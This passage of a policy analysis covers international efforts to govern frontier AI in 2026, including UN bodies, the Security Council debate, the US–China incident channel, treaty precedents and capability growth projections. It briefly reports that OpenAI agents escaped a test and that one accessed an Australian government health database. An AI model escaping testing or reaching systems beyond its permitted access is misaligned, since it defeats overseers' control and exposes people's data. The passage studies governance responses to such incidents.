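Both governments have also built their own groups. The US launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earth minerals. Its founding declaration is non-binding. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. They also report that the US and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunity at the summit.

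At that summit Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He suggested that countries seek "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, rather than build every layer of the technology at home.

China's group is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues think it reflects an ambition to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance.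 That ambition is hard to reconcile with Ma's call for the UN to be the main channel, although China could answer that a smaller organisation can carry out what the UN discusses.

Countries can join these groups and still work through the UN. Those that joined Pax Silica in June included Costa Rica, whose ambassador had helped lead the talks on the 2025 resolution, and El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the first Dialogue a few days later.

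Each government could set the agenda in its own group without winning over the whole UN. If either had wanted limits on frontier AI but distrusted the UN's procedures, it could have proposed them in its group first. Neither has presented its group as a way to restrict the most capable systems.

### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

Before 2026 the Security Council had held three formal meetings on AI, convened by Britain in July 2023, the US in December 2024 and the Republic of Korea in September 2025. Some members had also organised informal meetings on subjects such as disinformation. The discussions ranged from peacekeeping to autonomous weapons, and members disagreed about whether the Council had a role. Russia argued in 2025 that the Council's involvement would duplicate work done elsewhere. Slovenia suggested regular briefings, and at the end of 2025 issued a joint statement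 on AI and security with France, Denmark and Greece, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

France convened a fourth meeting on 23 September 2026. It was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Panel had published its brief on OpenAI's agents two days earlier. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate that year, compared with five speeches four years before.

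France argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical fields easier to obtain, and that this expertise can be used for harmful as well as peaceful ends. By that reasoning, frontier AI falls within the Council's responsibility for international security. Unlike the Dialogue, the Council can also address military AI and impose legal duties on states, though the United States and China can each veto them.

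Four guests briefed the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what they asked for.

| Speaker | Main requests | Closest to a binding limit |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Panel | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them | International agreements that promote AI that is safe by design |
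| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; secure channels for sharing threats | Companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can monitor them and keep them safe |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Shared tests for loss of control and misuse; notification of serious incidents | A narrow agreement to prohibit the use of AI to develop biological weapons, with ways to verify commitments |
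| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger global standards for disclosing incidents; wider use of open-source AI | Mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents did |

All four wanted better reporting of incidents. Altman's statement went furthest on development, since a government that wrote it into law would have to stop companies from building systems they could not show to be safe. But he proposed it as a principle for companies, and he called for common standards, not a treaty. Amodei's proposal would be easier to agree on, partly because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop biological weapons. A new agreement would add to the convention only if it required governments to check what AI models can do and to control access to dangerous capabilities.

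Delangue, whose company had been the victim of the July attack, was wary of the others' tone. He warned that science-fiction imagery could increase public fear and should not drive decisions. He was most concerned about an imbalance of power between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. A strict licensing system for frontier AI could make that imbalance worse.

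*China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the two Chinese developers were also expected to brief the Council. Xinhua's accounts of the meeting mention neither company, so the Council seems to have heard executives of American companies, but not of Chinese ones, describe the safeguards they would accept.

The governments disagreed more than the guests did. Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), gives the main positions. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN and to establish a global governance mechanism. Britain's foreign secretary said that governments must make sure AI is safe and companies are transparent,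 and that people would gain the full benefits only with regulation. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but wanted each state to choose its own controls.

Kratsios, speaking for the US, said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. He also warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He was rejecting both a limit and the UN as the place to make one.

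China's ambassador, Fu Cong, began by saying that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services. He criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and encouraged open-source AI, according to Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). On safety, he called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for firm action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. He also asked states to be cautious with military AI and to make sure that humans always make the final decision.

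Fu's call for cross-border emergency response would fit well with the incident reporting that the four guests requested. He wanted to stop terrorists and criminals, whom every government already opposes, but he did not name any system or practice that states should prohibit their own developers from pursuing.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

While the Council was meeting in New York, Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit. On 20 September, in Manhattan, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The two countries would flag incidents that threatened national security, according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

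Five days later the two governments had a short agreement. China's text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains three commitments on AI:

- to establish a China–US AI Dialogue, in which the two sides exchange views on risks and benefits;
- to hold the next exchange in November 2026;
- to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

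The White House published nearly the same terms as China, and ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI" because Trump dislikes the term "AI", so the wording does not mean that the channel covers only systems more capable than humans.

Neither text defines an incident. As Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it is unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American hospital network, the published terms would not require China to report it by any deadline or hand over any records. Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. That hotline did not limit any weapon either,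 though the two sides later signed treaties that limited several.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it set up as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two countries' militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

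The arrangement shows that the Trump administration will discuss AI risks with a rival when the talks are small and it controls the agenda. The two leading AI powers have now agreed between themselves on a version of the incident-sharing that the Assembly left out of the 2025 resolution. An American company's agent had entered Australia's health database, but neither Australia nor the other 190 UN members are part of the arrangement.

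### Has China endorsed a limit on its own developers?

Since 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to register their algorithms and, in many cases, pass a security assessment first. In September 2026, Chinese authorities also published the third version of an AI safety framework, which updates their classification of risks and recommends countermeasures. China therefore has no objection in principle to binding its own developers. An international limit would be different because other governments would help set it and would want to check that China was complying.

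China has supported a few international statements that come close to limits on AI. It co-sponsored the 2024 resolution that asked states not to use AI systems incompatible with human rights law. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement is legally binding. The nuclear statement is the clearest restriction on AI that both powers have accepted, and it applies to their armed forces, not to companies.

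China has worded such support carefully before. In 2018 its delegation at the UN talks on autonomous weapons said it wanted a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not on their development. A similar distinction for frontier AI would allow a Chinese company to train a dangerous model as long as nobody released it. Supporters of limits would not accept that, because an agent can escape during testing, as OpenAI's did.

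Chinese officials now speak more openly about losing control of AI. At the Council's first AI meeting in 2023, China warned that AI must not become a "runaway horse". ChinaTechNews's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said during his visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control, and that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Such a warning carries weight inside the Party, but it is not a negotiating position.

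China has endorsed the aim of human control, but in these statements it did not name any threshold, capability or kind of training that it would forbid its developers if others did the same.

### Is the objection to the UN or to limits?

A government can oppose a limit itself, or only the forum where others want to set it. Supporters of limits can meet the second objection by moving the talks.

The US objects both to the UN as a venue and to limits themselves. It has been openly hostile to negotiating at the UN since September 2025, but it also had at least two good opportunities to seek limits elsewhere in 2026, and neither produced any. The Pax Silica summit, where it could choose its partners, produced a statement in favour of growth. The summit with Xi, whose restraint it would most need, produced a channel for exchanging information. At home, Trump's executive order on frontier models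 expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, and in September he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", according to Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*. Moving the negotiations out of the UN would therefore remove only one of the US objections.

US actions have been less consistent than US speeches. The US restricts chip exports, forced a company to withdraw two models, and wants to hear about dangerous incidents in China. All of these are national security controls on AI. Washington might accept a limit presented as a way to stop a rival or a terrorist group from obtaining a dangerous system, but it would not accept one presented as global governance.

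China accepts the UN as a venue, but no government has proposed a specific limit on frontier AI there, so China has not had to accept or refuse one. A cap on the largest training runs might appeal to China because it would restrict American companies first. But it could also keep China in second place, and Fu's complaint about exclusive circles suggests that China would ask for access to advanced chips in return. The US kept chips out of even the modest talks on incidents, so chip access could be the hardest part of any bargain.

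Supporters of limits could easily test China's position by proposing a first step for the common understandings, such as joint technical work on how to verify a training limit. If China agreed, its support for the UN would begin to affect its own developers. If it declined, other governments would know that its objection did not depend on the venue.

The US position may change again. The United States convened the Security Council on AI, and less than a year later, under a new president, it rejected global governance. But Trump's term runs until January 2029, more than a year after the Compact review opens in September 2027.

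## How have UN talks become binding law before?

The United States could not stop other governments from opening treaty talks on AI in the General Assembly, because no state has a veto there, but it could stay out of the treaty. Most binding rules made at the UN depend on each state's consent. Only the Security Council can bind states without their consent, and the United States and China each have a veto there.

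| Route | Who can block it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Assembly resolution opens treaty talks | A majority of the states voting; any single state, if the talks run by consensus | States that ratify the treaty | Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 |
| A framework treaty, then protocols with specific duties | Depends on the treaty's voting rule; under consensus, any party | States that ratify the protocol | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
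| A Security Council decision under Chapter VII of the UN Charter | Any of the five permanent members, or seven of the 15 members together | All UN members | Resolution 1540, 2004 |

### Talks opened by the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty first draft a resolution that names the subject, sets up a negotiating committee or conference, and usually gives it a deadline. The General Assembly adopts the resolution by a majority of the states voting yes or no, or by two thirds if it treats the question as important. Delegates then negotiate a text, adopt it and open it for signature. The treaty enters into force once the number of states specified in its text have ratified it.

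The climate convention went through these steps quickly. The official record of the UN General Assembly's *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1990) shows that the Assembly opened the talks without a vote on 21 December 1990. It told negotiators to take account of the work of the UN's climate panel and to finish before a summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. According to the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, a committee open to all member states held five sessions and adopted the text on 9 May 1992, less than four weeks before the summit opened. By the end of the summit 154 states had signed the convention, and it entered into force on 21 March 1994.

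The fixed date in Rio helped because governments did not want to arrive with nothing to sign. The 2025 resolution sets a weaker deadline, since the common understandings are due in time for the Compact review but no committee is drafting a treaty for governments to sign there.

The Arms Trade Treaty took longer. It forbids governments to export conventional weapons that they know will be used for atrocities, and requires them to assess the risks of other exports. The George W. Bush administration voted against starting the process in 2006. The Obama administration agreed to negotiate in 2009, on condition that the conference decide by consensus, which gave every participant a veto. A first conference failed in July 2012. That December the Assembly voted 133 to none, with 17 abstentions, to hold a final one, according to the UN General Assembly's *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2012).

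Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at the final conference on 28 March 2013. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which did not require consensus and adopted it five days later. The UN General Assembly's *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) records 154 votes in favour, the same three states against, and 23 abstentions.

The Assembly's vote to adopt the Arms Trade Treaty did not bind states that did not ratify the treaty, as an adviser to the Assembly's president pointed out in Inter Press Service's *U.N. Greenlights Long-Awaited Arms Trade Treaty* (2013). The vote also poorly predicted which states would join. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN General Assembly Adopts Arms Trade Treaty In Overwhelming Vote*, the United States was among the resolution's 12 original sponsors, and China, India and Russia abstained. The United States signed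 the treaty but never ratified it, and in 2019 the first Trump administration announced that the country would not become a party. China, which had abstained, joined in 2020.

Supporters of a limit on frontier AI could therefore get a text adopted despite a few objectors. But the three states that blocked the arms treaty were minor exporters, so the treaty could work fairly well without them. An AI treaty that the United States or China opposed would be closer to the ban on nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

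The Assembly opened talks on that ban in December 2016 by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. The conference could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote, so opponents could not block it by taking part. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies stayed away. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against, and Singapore abstained. The treaty entered into force in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it, so it does not require any of them to give up weapons.

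Supporters of the ban hope it will make nuclear weapons less acceptable over time, and some pension funds have stopped investing in the companies that build them. A similar treaty on AI might have more direct effects because AI models, unlike nuclear weapons, are sold to customers abroad. If the parties closed their markets to models trained in breach of the treaty, developers in states outside it would lose sales. They would lose more if large markets such as the EU, India and Japan were among the parties.

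States that oppose a negotiation sometimes join it anyway. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to open talks on a cybercrime convention proposed by Russia. The United States and the EU's members voted against, partly because they feared that authoritarian governments would use the convention to police speech. They took part anyway to influence the text, and in December 2024 the Assembly adopted the convention without a vote. The Stimson Center notes that it opened for signature in 2025. The US might join AI talks for the same reason if it expected them to affect its companies. But the cybercrime convention mainly requires states to prosecute criminals and help each other collect evidence, which is a much smaller burden on its opponents than a cap on training would be.

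### Framework treaties and protocols

When governments agree that a problem exists but have not agreed on what to do about it, they can sign a framework treaty. The treaty usually sets a general aim, requires states to exchange information, and establishes a regular conference of the parties. More specific duties come later, in separate treaties called protocols.

The Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985 committed its parties to research on the ozone layer but restricted no chemical. The restrictions came in the Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987, which required parties to freeze and then halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments followed the same order on climate. The 1992 climate convention gave industrialised countries only a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels, and the Kyoto Protocol of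 December 1997 set binding caps.

Voting rules determine who can block a protocol. The ozone treaties allow a vote if efforts to reach consensus fail. The parties to the climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they normally decide by consensus, and a few oil producers have often held up decisions. A state can also join a framework convention and refuse its protocol, as the United States did when it ratified the climate convention within months of its adoption but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

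Large producers may also have leverage over a protocol through its conditions for entering into force. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from states that accounted for at least two thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals it controlled in 1986. Kyoto needed 55 parties, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the Bush administration rejected Kyoto in 2001, the protocol could reach that share only if Russia ratified. Russia did so in November 2004, months after the EU agreed to back its entry into the World Trade Organization.

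Such a condition reassures the first states to ratify that they will not be restraining themselves alone. In an AI treaty, it would give the United States an effective veto. The United States has about three quarters of the world's known AI computing power, so a treaty that required ratification by states with half of that power could not enter into force without it.

Negotiators on AI might find another part of the Montreal Protocol, its adjustment procedure, more useful. It lets the parties tighten the timetable for a chemical the protocol already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The adjustment normally binds every party after six months, including those that voted against it, without ratification. To add a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the states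 that ratify it.

With a similar procedure, parties to an AI treaty could lower a training threshold as it went out of date. But each government would have to accept in advance that other states could outvote it on later thresholds. The US already objects to standards made by states with no frontier developer, so it may find this harder to accept than the initial threshold.

### An order from the Security Council

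The Security Council can make law without waiting for countries to ratify it. To do so, it must determine that something threatens international peace, and then act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. A decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. The Charter requires all UN members to carry out the decision.

The Council usually applies this power to one country or conflict. On 28 April 2004, in resolution 1540, it unanimously set general rules instead. Existing treaties prohibited states from spreading weapons of mass destruction but dealt much less with terrorists and smugglers. The resolution required every state to outlaw the making, acquisition or transfer of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by anyone not acting under a state's lawful authority, and to control related materials and exports. President Bush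 had asked for such a resolution about seven months earlier, in September 2003.

Several governments, including India and Pakistan, questioned whether 15 states should legislate for all the others. Pakistan, then on the Council, voted for the text after the sponsors amended it. Compliance has been uneven, and many governments took years to pass even some of the required legislation. A committee reviews national reports and helps states draft laws, but it cannot inspect a laboratory.

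Resolution 1540 may already cover a small part of what people fear from AI. It requires states to prohibit private individuals and groups from trying to develop biological weapons or assisting others who try, whether or not they use an AI model. It probably does not cover a developer whose model helps a terrorist without the developer's knowledge.

A new resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could require every state to forbid the training of very large models without a government licence and an outside inspection. It would immediately bind any country to which developers might otherwise move. But the United States and China could each veto it. Resolution 1540 left the permanent members' own arsenals alone, and if they ever agreed on a resolution about frontier AI, it would probably leave their own programmes alone too.

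### Did scientific assessment bring about the treaties?

The case for the Panel and the Dialogue as groundwork for law rests partly on environmental history. Oweke argues from the examples of climate change and biodiversity that a well-balanced scientific body can spur collective action. The record is mixed, as the table shows.

| Subject | Scientific assessment | What moved states | What they accepted |
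|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | International assessments before and after the 1987 protocol | Fear of skin cancer, prospective substitutes, US leadership, trade measures | Binding cuts, later a phase-out |
| Climate | A panel from 1988, with its first report in 1990 | Scientific warnings and public concern, then European leadership and emissions trading | General duties in 1992; caps for industrialised countries in 1997 |
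| Biodiversity | No comparable panel until 2012 | Control over genetic resources, and money for poorer countries | General duties in 1992 |
| Autonomous weapons | No scientific panel | Humanitarian concern, so far without the main military powers | No new obligation by the end of November 2026 |

Ozone is the strongest precedent. Two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, now known as the ozone hole. Negotiators in Montreal did not yet have proof that CFCs were the cause. The decisive measurements came from aircraft flying over Antarctica while the negotiators met, and scientists announced the first results about two weeks after the protocol was signed. Governments therefore accepted binding limits based on a theory, computer models and an alarming observation that the models had not predicted.

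The limits were also affordable. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, the American firm DuPont, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. US manufacturers expected rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face the same ones. The US government, which led the push for deep cuts, estimated that the benefit of preventing skin cancers would far exceed the cost. The protocol required parties to stop trading the chemicals with non-parties, so countries that stayed out would lose access to them. In 1990 the parties agreed on a fund to pay developing countries' costs, and China and India joined soon afterwards.

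Scholars disagree about how much of this to credit to science. Edward Parson argued in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that authoritative assessments were crucial because they influenced negotiators in a way that the same findings, published in separate papers, had not. Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta, in *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994), explained countries' positions on ozone and acid rain mainly by the damage each expected and what it would have to pay to reduce pollution. Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), put more weight on the protocol's design, since its trade restrictions made staying out costly.

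These explanations are partly compatible. A government needs scientists to estimate the damage it faces, so an assessment can change what the government sees as its interests. But if restraint is expensive and outsiders can profit from it, a better assessment may not be enough.

As with CFCs, only a few companies make frontier AI, and a few others supply the chips, but substitutes are harder to find. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its July report that task-specific AI is easier to govern in high-stakes fields than general-purpose AI, and listed measurable benefits from task-specific AI in medicine, science and farming. A hospital can detect eye disease without a frontier model, but a company that wants one agent to write software, run experiments and negotiate contracts has no narrow substitute. Governments may also expect frontier AI to decide a war, which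 none expected of CFCs.

Governments had begun preparing to negotiate a climate treaty before the climate panel delivered its first report in August 1990. The Assembly opened negotiations four months after the report. The Noordwijk Declaration, which ministers agreed in November 1989 and the United Nations circulated, mentions that the governing bodies of the UN's environment and weather agencies had already asked their heads that year to prepare for negotiations on a climate convention. The report gave negotiators a common account of the problem and probably strengthened the case for acting, but the idea of a treaty came before it.

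It also did not settle what the treaty should require. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Establishment of the INC/FCCC* lists binding commitments, targets and timetables, finance and technology transfer among the most contentious issues. The United States refused binding targets, and the convention contained none. By 1997 the panel had found a discernible human influence on the climate, the EU was pressing for deep cuts, and the Americans had obtained emissions trading to lower the cost. In July of that year the US Senate still voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States without also setting limits for developing countries, which included China. Few senators disputed the panel's findings in that vote. They objected that competitors would remain free to emit, and a Senate asked to approve a cap on AI training would surely raise the same objection.

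The political scientist Peter Haas credited a network of scientists and officials with much of the success on ozone, but he was more doubtful about the climate panel. In *When Does Power Listen to Truth?* (2004), he argued that scientific advice has the most influence when experts develop it at a distance from politics, and that governments had kept the climate panel too close to politics. If he is right, the AI Panel's freedom from government approval is an advantage. Its yearly reports are also an advantage because, according to Oweke, an assessment cycle takes six to seven years for the climate panel and about three for the biodiversity panel.

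Governments negotiated the biodiversity convention without such a panel. They adopted it in May 1992 and founded the expert panel on biodiversity in April 2012. Developing countries wanted recognition of their right to control the plants, animals and genes on their territory, and a share of the profits when foreign companies used them. Richer countries wanted conservation and continued access. The bargain produced a treaty that almost every country has joined, although the United States never ratified it. The convention contains few precise limits. After the panel reported in 2019 that about a million species faced extinction, governments responded with targets for 2030 that are not legally binding.

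So a treaty can be made without a panel, and an alarming report from a panel does not guarantee a binding treaty. What governments asked for at the Geneva Dialogue is closer to the biodiversity agreement than to the ozone one. Under the biodiversity agreement, poorer countries obtained rights and money in return for accepting general duties. It is a less encouraging model for anyone who wants a numerical limit that applies to every developer.

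### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are the closest precedent for the Dialogue, because states there have discussed a form of AI with no scientific panel to advise them. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty with protocols on landmines, incendiary weapons and other arms, decided to discuss the subject, and they have done so in Geneva since 2014.

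The convention's parties decide by consensus, but in 1995 they still agreed on a protocol against lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used such weapons widely. However, blinding lasers offered only a modest military advantage, and armies expect much more from autonomy.

At their 2021 review conference, the parties "stopped short of launching negotiations", according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021). Two years later, they asked an expert group of government delegates only to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature (quoted in CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 2025). A single state could hold up even routine business. In November 2024, Russia blocked the rules of procedure for the annual meeting, and delegates lost much of the first day, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW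 meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024).

The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, its chair later told delegates, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. To reach agreement, the group dropped references to the design and development of the weapons, and to their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Türkiye's delegate said the work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, according to another United Nations transcript.

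The loss of "design and development" is a warning for supporters of limits on frontier AI, because a rule that covered only use would not have applied to the test that OpenAI's agents escaped from.

Supporters of a treaty on AI weapons had some momentum going into the November 2026 review conference. Seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible for the issue, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that on 29 October, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the issue.

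The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The expert group received two more years to write an international instrument, and states put off deciding whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026) names only Russia as blocking formal negotiations. Campaigners counted 98 of the 128 parties as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

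The Swiss hosts called the decision a significant step forward, and the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. Both reactions are reasonable. After 13 years, the delegates have an agreed set of elements and an instruction to write a text, and the Dialogue has neither for any kind of AI. But the delegates still have no binding rule, and armies have spent those years developing the weapons.

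Supporters could now take the subject to the General Assembly, as the sponsors of the Arms Trade Treaty did, and the 163 votes suggest they would win. They would then have to decide whether a treaty without Russia and the United States was worth having. Most have stayed with the consensus forum so far because the military powers are in it.

### How long would an AI treaty take?

The pace of earlier agreements gives a rough idea of when a text might follow if the General Assembly opened negotiations on frontier AI in December 2027, three months after the start of the session that includes the Compact review.

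AI agents would keep improving in the meantime. If the length of task they can complete doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table applies this formula to each date with doubling times of four and seven months, the ends of the range given by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

| Precedent | Date for AI at the same pace | Months after December 2027 | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
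|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540, from US request to binding decision | July 2028 | 7 | 2 times | 3 times |
| Climate convention, adoption | May 2029 | 17 | 5 times | 19 times |
| Climate convention, entry into force | March 2031 | 39 | 48 times | 860 times |
| Cybercrime convention, adoption | December 2032 | 60 | 380 times | 33,000 times |

The cybercrime talks lost more than a year to the pandemic, so a similar committee might now work somewhat faster. The climate row makes binding limits look quicker to reach than they were, because the 1992 convention contained no cap on emissions. Governments adopted Kyoto's caps seven years after the Assembly opened the talks, and the caps became binding law 14 years after the talks opened. At that pace, the first binding limits on AI would be ready for signature in December 2034 and in force in February 2042.

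The growth figures are much less certain than the dates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several reasons for caution. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the answers. Agents do worse on messier work. The measure also requires agents to succeed only half the time, and a government or company would want a much higher success rate before relying on them for anything important.

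METR also warned in May 2026 that its tests could not reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours. The uncertainty was already large around and below that ceiling. For one Claude model, plausible values ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The last column of the table goes far beyond anything researchers could test. If agents could handle a 100-hour task in December 2027, 33,000-fold growth would bring them to tasks that take one person more than 1,600 working years, and nobody has designed such a test.

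The choice of doubling time also makes a large difference over several years. The Panel's chart gives 6.6 months for the longer trend and 4.6 months for the period since October 2024. By March 2031, the first would produce about 60-fold growth and the second about 360-fold. A shortage of chips or electricity could slow the trend, and AI systems that improve their own successors could speed it up.

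Even at the slowest of these rates, agents could exceed a fixed technical threshold during the talks. This is a reason to include an adjustment procedure like Montreal's in the first text and to leave the numbers out of the parts that need ratification.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties. It notes that some experts conclude governments cannot ratify and implement such treaties in the short to medium term, while others suggest starting with a treaty between two states. It also describes several complete draft treaties for many states, including a UN treaty on dangerous AI by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, which an international organisation would monitor and enforce. An existing draft would save negotiators some weeks, but it would do little to settle the disputes over money, inspection and competitors that took up most of the time in earlier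 talks.

Governments can shorten a negotiation by doing more before it starts. The formal talks on the Montreal Protocol lasted nine months, from December 1986 to September 1987. Delegates already had a framework convention, a recent scientific assessment and the results of several years of workshops on the cost of controls. For AI, similar preparation would include developing and testing methods for verifying a limit on training, which governments could begin before the Assembly votes on any mandate.

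## Have the AI summits produced more than the UN?

Governments could also prepare for a treaty at the AI summits, which began more than two and a half years before the first Dialogue. Governments and companies have made more specific promises about frontier AI at the summits than at the UN. But all these promises are voluntary, and the most specific date from May 2024. The two summits since then have dealt mainly with other subjects.

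### What happened at each summit

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misuse them or fail to control them. They promised to study these risks together but did not promise to prohibit anything.

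On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the EU met the main Western developers without China. In a statement the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders test frontier models before and after release. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute to do this work. But in April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to testing before release had not yet given the institute access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. By then the United States, Japan and Singapore had founded institutes too, as the UK government noted at the next summit. The American institute, since renamed, now has testing agreements with five developers.

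The Republic of Korea and Britain led the second summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, explaining how it would measure severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. The companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below that point, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. No other text from the summits, the Panel or the Dialogue comes as close to a limit on development. However, each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it.

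The companies partly followed through. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. The summit did not prompt all of these frameworks. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted theirs before Seoul, and the commitments drew on them. The count also doesn't show whether any company has held back a model because of its framework.

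At the AI Seoul Summit, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China took part but signed neither.

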